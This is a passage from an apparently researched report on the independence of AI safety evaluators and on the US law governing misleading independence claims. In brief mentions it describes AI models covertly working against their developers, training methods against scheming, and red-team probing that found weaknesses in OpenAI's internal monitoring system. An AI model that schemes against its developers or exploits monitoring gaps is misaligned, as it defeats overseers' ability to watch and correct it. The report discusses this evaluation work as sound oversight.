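SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. SecureBio's rule, described above, bars developers from removing results to hide a model's performance, but a developer whose approval is required could block the whole report. Anthropic nevertheless discusses SecureBio in a post about "independent evaluators". People who read about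 the tiers can see the difference, but someone who later reads only that an independent evaluator checked the chapter would not know about it.

Accenture has a different kind of tie to Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic described Accenture's work as "independent evaluation" and said that each firm planned to spend at least $1 billion on expanding it over five years. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the work, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools.

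Anthropic published its test of independence a month after that announcement, and whether Accenture meets it depends on whether one considers the whole firm or only Faculty, the specialist business that leads the evaluation. Accenture is one of the largest consulting firms in the world and does not need Anthropic's fees to survive, but Faculty could come to depend on them if Anthropic became its main client for this work. Anthropic conceded that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that many details were still open.

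### The case against METR's independence

In September 2026, METR also described its test of Claude Opus 5.5 as an "independent, predeployment evaluation". It has been more careful with the word "audit". In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had only piloted informal procedures with the companies, using some non-public access.

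Much of Gyges's criticism, published four days after Amodei's essay, rests on METR's own disclosures. METR had written that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges compared this with accountancy, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and argued that by this standard METR would probably have to step aside from work on Anthropic.

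Neither side disputes these facts, but they disagree about whether rules for accountants should apply to a small research field in which most of the experts know one another. The supplier audits discussed earlier give Gyges some support, because auditors reported fewer violations when they returned to a factory they had already inspected. Friendship between METR and Anthropic staff could have a similar effect, though no study has tested it.

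Another accusation, made in September by the writer Kevin Bass, is that METR's funding traces back to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who acquired a stake in Anthropic. Bass says Moskovitz's shares help to fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises the argument but says Protos has not evaluated whether it is true. Forbes has estimated that the donated shares could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation, they would be worth more than $7 billion.

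Moskovitz answered that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Public records do not settle the matter. Good Ventures' latest tax filing lists its private investments only in broad categories and does not name Anthropic. METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it does not rule them out. Even if the money did reach METR, someone would still have to show that the donors had put pressure on METR, or that METR had softened a finding to please them.

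METR's funding policy covers money from AI companies and their staff, but not from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. METR handles other conflicts by disclosing them, and promises that if it cannot remove a conflict, it will report it in the relevant assessment.

METR has also cut some ties over time. In an earlier, undated post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses those donations, so its statement that it accepts no money from lab staff is true of its current policy but was not always true. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, has also written that she sold all her shares in the company to reduce real or perceived conflicts with METR's work.

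In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in that part of its February 2026 risk report. The evaluators had read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator that simply wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published that judgment. But this is one review, and no second team with the same access has checked whether a stricter reviewer would have gone further.

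People accuse METR both of going easy on Anthropic and of being too alarmed about AI, and both charges could be true. METR says publicly that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and Anthropic's leaders have said much the same. An evaluator that shares a company's view of which dangers matter could be strict about those dangers and give little attention to others, even if no one paid for the result.

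### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment (how well they follow human intentions), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Depending on the work, the assessors may see source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). The assessors' tasks and terms differ.

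| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers during training, testing and use inside the company | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may interview |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower scope than METR proposed in October |
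| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Embedded researchers, who write mainly for OpenAI's own staff and also publish |

Apollo Research published the most about how the arrangement works. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it called its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

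A separate rule applies to what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers might then learn that Apollo had heard something it could not use, but not what it was.

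Critics focused on access. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

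Mother Jones argued in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. It also reported that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the research teams. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The lawsuit is a reason to check the article's facts, but the assessors' own announcements support its main point about OpenAI's control over access.

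In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi was more favourable and called the four organisations good picks, but he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI also says the programme supports its promises under the White House accord, and thezvi found it plausible that it fulfils them. Both judgements can be correct, because Altman's commitment is more specific than the accord. "Employee-like access" can be compared with the actual terms, and an employee who could not read Slack or speak freely to colleagues would be unusual. The accord does not define "independent", so it is much easier to satisfy.

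Limited access affects what an evaluator can conclude, even if nobody tries to influence it. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI, they initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described in their report as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

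Goodfire fits the word "independent" least well of the four. Mother Jones reported that the company plans to use its own interpretability platform, software for examining what happens inside a model, to monitor training and to "debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment". This work is part of building the model. An organisation that helps to fix a fault and then reports on the model is partly reviewing its own work, and could not count as a Type A body under ISO/IEC 17020. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire may do more to make the models safe than a detached evaluator would, but its work resembles consulting.

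Apollo Research has also published joint work with OpenAI that tests OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims), which is close to what Apollo will now assess. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", while METR refuses money from AI companies. Readers cannot tell from the word "independent" which of these policies an assessor follows.

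### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, six weeks before it announced its assessors. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that work.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual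 property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he denied sharing any. Both researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and they denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also referred to a significant breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, but did not say what it was. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that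 the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have never received the details. The accounts could also overlap, since an employee whose job is to brief an evaluator might sincerely think that sharing a document is part of that job while the employer disagrees. The feared immediate break with METR did not happen. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new ones. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors.

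The dispute matters for independence because evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company might search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, an evaluator with full control over its methods and report could still hear less from employees than before. Under OpenAI's terms, the company approves interviewees and confirms what they say. This protects its secrets but also makes it easy for the company to know who talked.

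### Three older cases

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of difficult, original mathematics problems. Epoch AI's paper on the benchmark did not at first mention that OpenAI had funded the work. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding in the paper.

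OpenAI also turned out to have access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI held back a set of problems to check whether it had done so. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch.

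Epoch AI does not seem to have favoured its funder, OpenAI, in its own testing. When it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI had reported a higher score using a different version with more computing power, so the figures do not prove that either was wrong. The harm was that readers in November 2024 could not take Epoch AI's tie to OpenAI into account. Epoch AI now states on its website that it partnered with OpenAI on the benchmark and receives funding from large AI companies, including Google.

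Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers and also publishes leaderboards that rank their models. In June 2025 Meta bought about 49% of the company for roughly $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. Scale insisted that it remained independent, which was arguably true in terms of corporate control, since Meta's shares carried no votes. But its leaderboards compared Meta's models with those of Meta's rivals, and a company that manages itself can still profit from the success of one developer it ranks. People who followed the industry could learn of the deal from public reporting, but someone who simply looked up a ranking might not have known about it.

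HireVue sells software that helps employers assess job applicants by video interview. In January 2021 it publicised an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of harmful algorithms. HireVue quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that the audit covered only the software's use in assessing early-career candidates. It did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked. HireVue announced that it was dropping that feature at the same time as it publicised the audit. It also restricted how people who obtained the report could share it. O'Neil's reputation for toughness made the audit persuasive, but HireVue had commissioned and paid for it, and controlled how the public heard about it.

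### False, incomplete or disputed

The law treats a claim of independence differently depending on whether the claim is false, it is true but leaves out a tie, or the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether the word "independent" fits them.

None of the cases above contains a proven false statement about independence. METR's statement that it has not accepted funding from AI companies is precise enough to be disproved, but nobody has identified a payment that contradicts it. Bass's allegation concerns donors, whom the statement does not cover. Altman's promise of employee-like access was also precise, but it concerned the future. OpenAI now says it gives assessors "deep access". If OpenAI called the November terms employee-like, critics could test that statement against Apollo's account.

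The clearest omission is in FrontierMath before December 2024. Epoch AI had published accurate information about the benchmark's math problems but left out the fact most likely to change how readers saw OpenAI's score. The announcements by Anthropic and Accenture belong here too, since neither company mentioned their other business together. HireVue left out how narrow its audit was. This omission concerns the audit's scope rather than a tie to the auditor, but it misleads in much the same way, because readers assume an outside auditor's approval covers more than it does.

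The disputes over METR, SecureBio and OpenAI's four assessors are mostly about what "independent" means. METR and Gyges agree that METR's staff have friends at AI companies, but disagree about whether an evaluator with such friends is independent. How a claim is classified can also depend on its audience. People who knew about Meta's shares in Scale AI could argue about whether the company was independent, but its description of itself as independent would have been incomplete for a customer who did not.

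A regulator could disprove a false claim with a single document, such as an invoice. To act on an omission, it would also have to show that the missing fact mattered to readers. If everyone agrees on the facts, as with METR's friendships, a court would first have to decide what readers understand "independent" to mean.

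## Which existing laws reach a misleading claim of independence?

US laws against sellers misleading their customers can already cover a misleading claim of independence, without a new AI statute. The broadest is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, enforces it. The FTC has also issued narrower rules, and other laws let prosecutors, states and competitors sue.

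### What the FTC has to prove

The FTC still identifies deception using the test in its 1983 policy statement. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression*, a research group's response to an FTC proposal on AI, the test has three elements. A company's representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

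A developer makes an express claim of independence when it calls its evaluator "independent," and it may make an implied one when it writes only that outside specialists examined its model. To decide whether the page implies independence, the FTC considers the page as a whole and can also use surveys, expert testimony or tests of how people read an advertisement.

If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would read it. Specialists who study system cards know that outside testers often work on the developer's terms, but a hospital administrator comparing chatbots probably does not. So private standards for evaluators would not settle a deception case, because an evaluator could satisfy AEF-1 and still mislead customers who expect "independent" to mean "unpaid".

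The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that companies advertise what they think customers care about. Fathom's interviews with business customers support the presumption here. The FTC also treats claims and omissions as material if they significantly involve health or safety. A hospital would care whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but the agency would find it harder to argue that a test of whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons affects which one someone buys.

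In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the presumption that a claim matters to customers should not cover statements companies make under political pressure. A developer that signed the White House accord in front of the president could use this argument about its promise there of an independent auditor. Even if a court agreed, the FTC would lose only the presumption and could still prove that the promise mattered to customers. The argument also would not help a developer that later repeated the promise in its own advertising.

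### Company-controlled reviewers, endorsements and seals

The FTC rule *Company-controlled review websites or entities* (2024), 16 CFR 465.6, prohibits a business from presenting reviews or opinions as independent if they come from an organisation it owns, controls or operates. The rule applies if the reviews cover a category that includes the business or its products. The misrepresentation must be material, but it can be implied.

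FTC staff say, in answers that do not bind the agency, that the rule covers a company that invents a seal and awards it to its own products. They say it does not stop a company from publishing tests by an affiliated institute if the institute's opinions are independent. If a company expressly calls its own review site independent, a notice that it owns the site does not correct the false claim, but a clear notice may be enough if the site only implies independence. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations, but private individuals cannot sue under the rule. The prohibition also appears in the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a form letter for warning companies.

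The FTC could easily apply its rule to a developer that founded an "independent safety institute", controlled its verdicts and had it rank chatbots. Few real evaluators fit that description. No developer owns METR, and giving METR's staff desks and passes does not amount to running the organisation. Scale AI comes closer because Meta has a stake in it, but Meta's shares carried no votes, so the FTC would have to argue that a large minority holding counts as ownership. If that argument succeeded, the rule would apply to what Meta said about Scale's leaderboards. Scale's own assurances would come under the general law of deception, because Scale was not ranking its own models.

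The FTC's Endorsement Guides are more useful for ties that fall short of control. They cover advertising messages that consumers are likely to take as the opinion of a person or organisation other than the advertiser. The advertiser must clearly disclose any connection between the endorser and the seller that might affect the endorsement's credibility and that the audience would not expect. A developer that quotes an evaluator's favourable finding in its sales material may be using an endorsement and, if so, would have to disclose an unexpected payment or a joint sales business.

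Developers would probably dispute the word "unexpected". Companies pay for their own financial audits, and a developer could argue that any business buyer assumes it paid for the AI evaluation too. That argument is weaker if the evaluator calls itself independent, because some readers take the word to mean that no payment took place. It is even weaker for ties that few outsiders would guess, such as an evaluator's contract to promote the developer's products.

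The FTC's Green Guides cover environmental marketing, not AI claims, but they show how the agency approaches certification. They treat it as deceptive to misrepresent that an independent third party certified a product. In one example, a manufacturer advertises a certificate without mentioning that the certifier is an industry trade association. The FTC would probably not consider this deceptive if a recognised standards body developed the criteria and an independent auditor applied them objectively. By analogy, a certificate from a body funded by AI developers could be acceptable if outsiders wrote the tests and judged the results. Under the guides, a seller with a certificate still needs evidence for its claims.

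Both sets of guides are the FTC's interpretation of section 5. A company that ignores them does not break the law for that reason alone, and the agency must still prove deception.

### Three cases about seals and rankings

From February 2009 to April 2010, Nonprofit Management LLC sold environmental certificates under the name Tested Green. It charged $189.95 for a "Rapid" certificate and $549.95 for a "Pro" certificate, and claimed to have issued more than 45,000. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011), the company never tested any of the businesses it certified and approved anyone who paid. It also advertised endorsements from two associations without disclosing that the owner of Tested Green ran both.

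The FTC alleged that Tested Green's certificate implied an independent and objective evaluation. It also held the company responsible for giving customers a logo and a web page that they could use to mislead others. Under the settlement, Tested Green may not misrepresent that anyone has evaluated a product's environmental benefits or that an endorser is independent, and it must disclose its connections with endorsers. The FTC approved the final order 5–0.

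Under the theory of supplying the means of deception, the FTC could pursue a for-profit evaluator that gave developers an "independently tested" badge after a superficial test, as well as the developers that displayed it. If a developer misquoted a careful report, the evaluator that wrote it would be in a much stronger position, because it had supplied nothing misleading.

SmartClick Media sold a similar product to websites that mostly offered health products such as dietary supplements. Visitors who clicked on its "Doctor Trusted" seal saw a certificate stating that an "independent medical doctor" had carefully evaluated the site. The FTC alleged that the company hired two freelance doctors who reviewed the products superficially and did not check whether advertising claims had support. About 800 websites bought the seals between 2013 and 2015. SmartClick settled in 2016 with a judgment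 of $603,588, most of which the FTC agreed to suspend once the company paid $35,000.

The complaint depended on how little the doctors did, so showing that they had no stake in the websites would not have helped SmartClick. Similarly, an AI evaluator with no ties to a developer could still help mislead people if the developer advertised a few hours of testing as a thorough independent evaluation.

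Perkins Coie's *LendEDU Agrees to Settle FTC Charges Alleging Deceptive Advertising Practices* (2020) reports that LendEDU, whose website compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards, described its information as "objective", "honest", "accurate" and "unbiased". The FTC alleged that companies could buy higher rankings, although LendEDU claimed that advertisers' payments did not affect them. LendEDU paid $350,000 and agreed not to misrepresent the objectivity of its rankings or the influence of payment on its content.

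The companies settled all three cases, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theories. The facts were also much more extreme than anything in the disputes about METR or Apollo Research, since nobody has shown that an AI evaluator sold a result or skipped the work. The payments would be small for a developer that has raised billions of dollars, but a company that violates a final FTC order risks civil penalties for each violation.

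### The government's case against Standard & Poor's

In 2013 the US Justice Department sued Standard & Poor's (S&P), the credit-rating agency discussed above, and its parent company, McGraw-Hill. *United States v. McGraw-Hill* is the closest precedent for a case about an AI evaluator because it concerned an outside assessor's claims about its own independence. The government relied on a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for certain frauds affecting banks, and it blamed S&P for about $5 billion in losses at federally insured banks and credit unions.

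Quinn Emanuel's *November 2013 Securities Litigation Update* describes two alleged schemes. In one, S&P told the public that its ratings were independent, objective and free of conflicts of interest while adjusting its models and avoiding downgrades to protect its market share. In the other, S&P issued ratings in 2007 that did not reflect its true opinion of more than 700 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of other debts, here largely mortgage bonds.

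S&P asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its statements about independence were puffery. Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world, and the law does not punish it as deception. S&P said its code of conduct and official policies were generic corporate statements that fell into this category.

Judge David Carter rejected the argument in July 2013. He called it "deeply and unavoidably troubling" because it meant that nobody should have relied on any of S&P's public statements about how it produced objective ratings. Posner recounts in *S&P Loses the First Round Against the DOJ* that S&P had submitted some of those statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, to support its application for official status. It had given others to Congress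 to avoid stricter regulation of the system in which issuers pay for ratings.

Carter also concluded that the policies' "shalls" and "must nots" were "specific assertions of current and ongoing policies", not vague goals, according to Legal Newsline's *Federal judge gives DOJ's lawsuit against S&P the green light*. When S&P argued that the banks issuing the securities had the same information and so could not have been fooled, he asked whether S&P was claiming that its ratings added no value at all. An AI evaluator would face the same difficulty if it argued in its defense that nobody takes claims of independence literally.

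S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. Half was a federal penalty, and 19 states and the District of Columbia shared the rest. S&P also accepted the facts set out in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*. S&P had promised in its code that the fee from an issuer "must not be a factor" in the rating. But in 2004 the head of the group that rated CDOs set goals for an updated rating model, including improving S&P's market share. In July 2005 S&P slowed the new model's release after an investment bank commented that S&P would lose business because of it.

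The statement also covers the months before the mortgage market collapsed. In February 2007, the staff who monitored existing ratings wanted to warn publicly about parts of roughly 30 mortgage deals. A committee that included people from the group rating new deals cut the list to 11. From then until July, S&P kept rating CDOs that contained such mortgage bonds without adjusting for the downgrades its analysts expected.

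The Justice Department said S&P had admitted facts showing that it misrepresented itself to investors. WGBH's *S&P Pays Nearly $1.38B To Settle Mortgage Crisis Claims* (2015) reported that S&P's parent pointed out that the settlement contained no findings of violations of law. Moody's, S&P's main rival, settled for nearly $864 million in 2017. Its agreement with the Justice Department resolved claims about, among other things, its statements on the independence of its ratings.

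Because S&P settled, no jury decided whether its claims were fraudulent. Carter's order came at a stage when a judge assumes the government's allegations are true, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. The order is persuasive mainly because of its reasoning about specific rules.

### Why shareholders lost over similar statements

A pension fund that had bought McGraw-Hill shares between 2004 and 2008 had already sued over S&P's claims of independence. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the claim in December 2012 in *Boca Raton Firefighters & Police Pension Fund v. Bahash*. One of the statements was a remark on a conference call that S&P's new code showed the company's dedication to a "transparent and independent decision-making process". The judges called such remarks puffery, too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

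After the Justice Department sued S&P, the fund tried to reopen the case, citing the government's complaint and a former S&P executive's testimony. The Second Circuit refused, two to one, in *Boca Raton Firefighters and Police Pension Fund v. Bahash* (2014). The majority accepted that the new material might show S&P delaying a rating model or worrying about its market share, but found that this did not make the statements any less general. Judge Chester Straub dissented because he thought the evidence suggested that S&P had not believed its own statements. The fund then asked the Supreme Court whether a verifiably false statement on an important matter could still be puffery. The court declined to hear the case in November 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's *Boca Raton Firefighters & Police Pension Fund v. Bahash* (2015).

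Differences between the cases explain part of the conflict. The pension fund had bought shares in the rating company, so it had to show that the statements mattered to the company's value. The government represented people who had bought securities that S&P rated, and to them a rating was useful only if it was independent. Shareholders also face stricter rules. They must identify each false statement precisely and give strong reasons to infer that the company intended to deceive or was reckless. The government could also cite firm prohibitions in S&P's code, while the fund's examples included general remarks by executives.

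These differences don't remove the conflict. The fund argued that the statements were directly about the ratings, but the Second Circuit answered that their vagueness mattered. Another New York judge later used the same distinction. Steptoe's *Judge Crotty* reports that he refused to dismiss shareholders' claims against Goldman Sachs and described the statements in *Bahash* as too open-ended, indefinite or subjective. The Second Circuit's two orders have no precedential effect, so a future judge could follow either approach to "independent".

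Vague claims of independence are therefore legally safer for an AI evaluator than precise ones, although readers learn much less from them. A court can test METR's precise statement about its funding, whereas a rival that wrote only that it was "committed to independence" could defend the phrase as puffery. Someone advising an evaluator purely on legal risk might recommend the vaguer wording.

### Audit reports have a definition to rely on

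The SEC avoids this problem with financial auditors because its rules specify which relationships destroy an auditor's independence. In September 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million over its audits of two public companies. One partner had an improperly close friendship with a client's chief financial officer, and another was romantically involved with a client's chief accounting officer. The SEC found that the firm's audit reports had misrepresented it as independent. Ernst & Young settled without admitting or denying the findings.

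The SEC did not need to show that the friendships had changed any figure in the accounts, or to survey investors about what "independent" means. The case is relevant to SE Gyges's complaint about friendships between METR's staff and people at AI companies, because it shows that accounting regulators punish such ties. But the SEC could act because accountants had accepted detailed rules, and METR has not claimed to follow those rules. If an AI evaluator claimed to meet a published standard, such as Type A status under ISO/IEC 17020, the FTC or a court could compare the claim with the standard's text.

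### Nonprofits and readers who are not customers

The FTC may be unable to act against some of the best-known AI evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, because they are nonprofits. Its authority over corporations covers those that operate for their own or their members' profit, and the International Center for Law & Economics notes that the FTC Act exempts genuine nonprofits. This exemption does not protect commercial evaluators, such as Vals AI and Accenture, or developers that repeat a nonprofit's claims in their own advertising.

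In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not cover a nonprofit association that brings substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. The FTC could make a similar argument about the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers. An evaluator funded by foundations, with no profit-making members, would be much harder for the FTC to regulate.

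Another problem is finding a customer whom the claim misled. An evaluator usually sells its work to a developer, which knows about the ties between them. The people most likely to be misled are those who read the report, and many of them buy nothing from the evaluator. S&P raised this point in its defence, because issuers paid its fees but the government alleged that it had deceived investors. The court responded that S&P knew issuers passed the fees on to investors, who therefore paid indirectly. Orrick's *“Order up!” FIRREA update* reports that the judge also accepted that an issuing bank could itself be a victim of misleading ratings of its own securities.

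Under section 5, the FTC could make a simpler argument than the one in the S&P case. If a developer uses an evaluation to sell its chatbot, the chatbot's buyers are the misled customers, and it does not matter who paid the evaluator. This argument is weaker for a report that an evaluator publishes on its own website for researchers and officials. A senator who read it and voted against a safety bill might have relied on a misleading claim of independence without buying anything. Whether such a claim is commercial speech is a separate constitutional question.

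### Competitors and states

The federal Lanham Act lets businesses sue over misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising. A commercial evaluator could sue a rival that won a contract from it by falsely claiming independence, and a developer could sue a competitor whose misleading safety claims lost it customers. The plaintiff must show harm to its sales or commercial reputation, so ordinary users and critics such as Gyges cannot sue under the Act.

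Puffery is a defence here too, because courts look for a specific, measurable claim that could be proved false. When the conservative media organisation PragerU sued over YouTube's professed commitment to free speech, a federal appeals court in California held that the statements were opinion or puffery. The claim "We took no money from the company we tested" would be different, because bank records could disprove it. Evaluators may still hesitate to sue one another, since the field is small, they often work together, and a defendant could demand documents about the plaintiff's own ties.

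States have their own consumer-protection laws, and many let private buyers sue, which section 5 does not. States used these laws against S&P. The Tennessee Attorney General's *$1.375 Billion State-Federal Settlement with Standard & Poor's* records $25 million for Tennessee, one of the states that led the case, and the D.C. Office of the Attorney General had sued S&P in D.C.'s local court. In the settlement, S&P promised to obey the consumer laws of every state involved. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that courts have not treated the FTC Act as displacing state advertising law.

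Coverage of nonprofits varies by state. State attorneys general also oversee charities, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) that they can sue fundraisers who defraud donors. That power could apply to an evaluator that raises money by promising independence, but the state would have to prove fraud, which takes more than showing that a statement was false.

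### Can anyone verify a claim of independence?

TechFreedom's objection to FTC enforcement would apply even if all these laws reached AI evaluators. In July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers away from accuracy. Szóka and colleagues replied that promises of objectivity are puffery, because nobody can measure objectivity without deciding what the correct answer was. They cited a 2004 petition asking the FTC to investigate whether the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. Timothy Muris, then the agency's chairman, declined, saying he could not evaluate the petition without evaluating the content of the news.

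The objection is about what AI models say, and only part of it applies to evaluators. The FTC would struggle to decide whether an evaluator's view of AI risk was fair, for much the same reason that it could not decide whether Fox was fair. But it acted against LendEDU by examining whether companies had paid for their rankings, which did not require knowing which student loan was best. Most ties between evaluators and developers, including fees, shares, job offers and the right to edit a report, leave similar records.

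Szóka and colleagues accept a similar distinction, writing that an AI system's product advice may be deceptive if it rests on a hidden financial interest. Bilal Sayyed, a TechFreedom colleague who used to direct the FTC's policy planning office, argued in his own comments that the agency "doesn't need a new theory" and should apply its existing framework.

The objection is stronger for ties that leave no record. A claim that an evaluator is "free from bias" covers its staff's beliefs and friendships as well as its income. A regulator could document the friendships, as the SEC did with Ernst & Young, but without an agreed rule it could not easily say how close a friendship must be to make the claim false.

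### A false, a half-true and a vague claim

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to hospitals and advertises it by saying, "The laboratory that tested our model receives no money from us." An invoice shows that the developer paid the laboratory $200,000. The claim is express, a hospital would read it literally, and the FTC would presume it was material. The agency would have a strong case against the developer even if the marketing staff did not know about the payment. If the laboratory were a business and had supplied the sentence, the FTC could also use its Tested Green theory against the laboratory. If the laboratory were a nonprofit, the agency could probably proceed only against the developer.

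Now suppose the sentence is "An independent laboratory found no serious failures". The laboratory designed the tests, reported honestly and accepted no fee for the work. But it earns much of its income by reselling the developer's software, and its contract allowed the developer to block publication. No single word is clearly false, so the FTC would have to show that leaving out those last two facts misled hospitals and affected their decisions. It could commission a survey that shows some hospital buyers the advertisement as published and others a version with the two facts added. If the second group trusted the result much less, the developer would struggle to argue that the omission was harmless. The Endorsement Guides would also support the FTC on the resale business, which few buyers would expect.

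Finally, suppose the developer writes "We work with leading independent experts to keep our AI safe". A court that followed *Bahash* would probably call this puffery, since the sentence identifies no expert, test or rule. Judge Carter's reasoning would not help the FTC much, because he relied on specific promises. The result could change if the developer placed the sentence above a list of named evaluators and a statement that none of them had a financial tie to the company, since the FTC considers the whole page. Even on its own, the sentence makes one claim that someone could check, which is that the developer has worked with outside experts.

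## What do the new AI audit laws say about independence?

Under deception law, a court has to decide what readers understand "independent" to mean. Legislators and regulators can define the term in advance, as the SEC did for financial auditors, and in 2026 some American lawmakers began to do so for AI. California enacted two laws on AI auditors on September 9. Illinois now requires outside checks on frontier developers, and a bill in Congress would create a federal licence for assessors. Each measure covers a particular kind of assessment, and the conditions they set differ considerably.

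### A title that California can award

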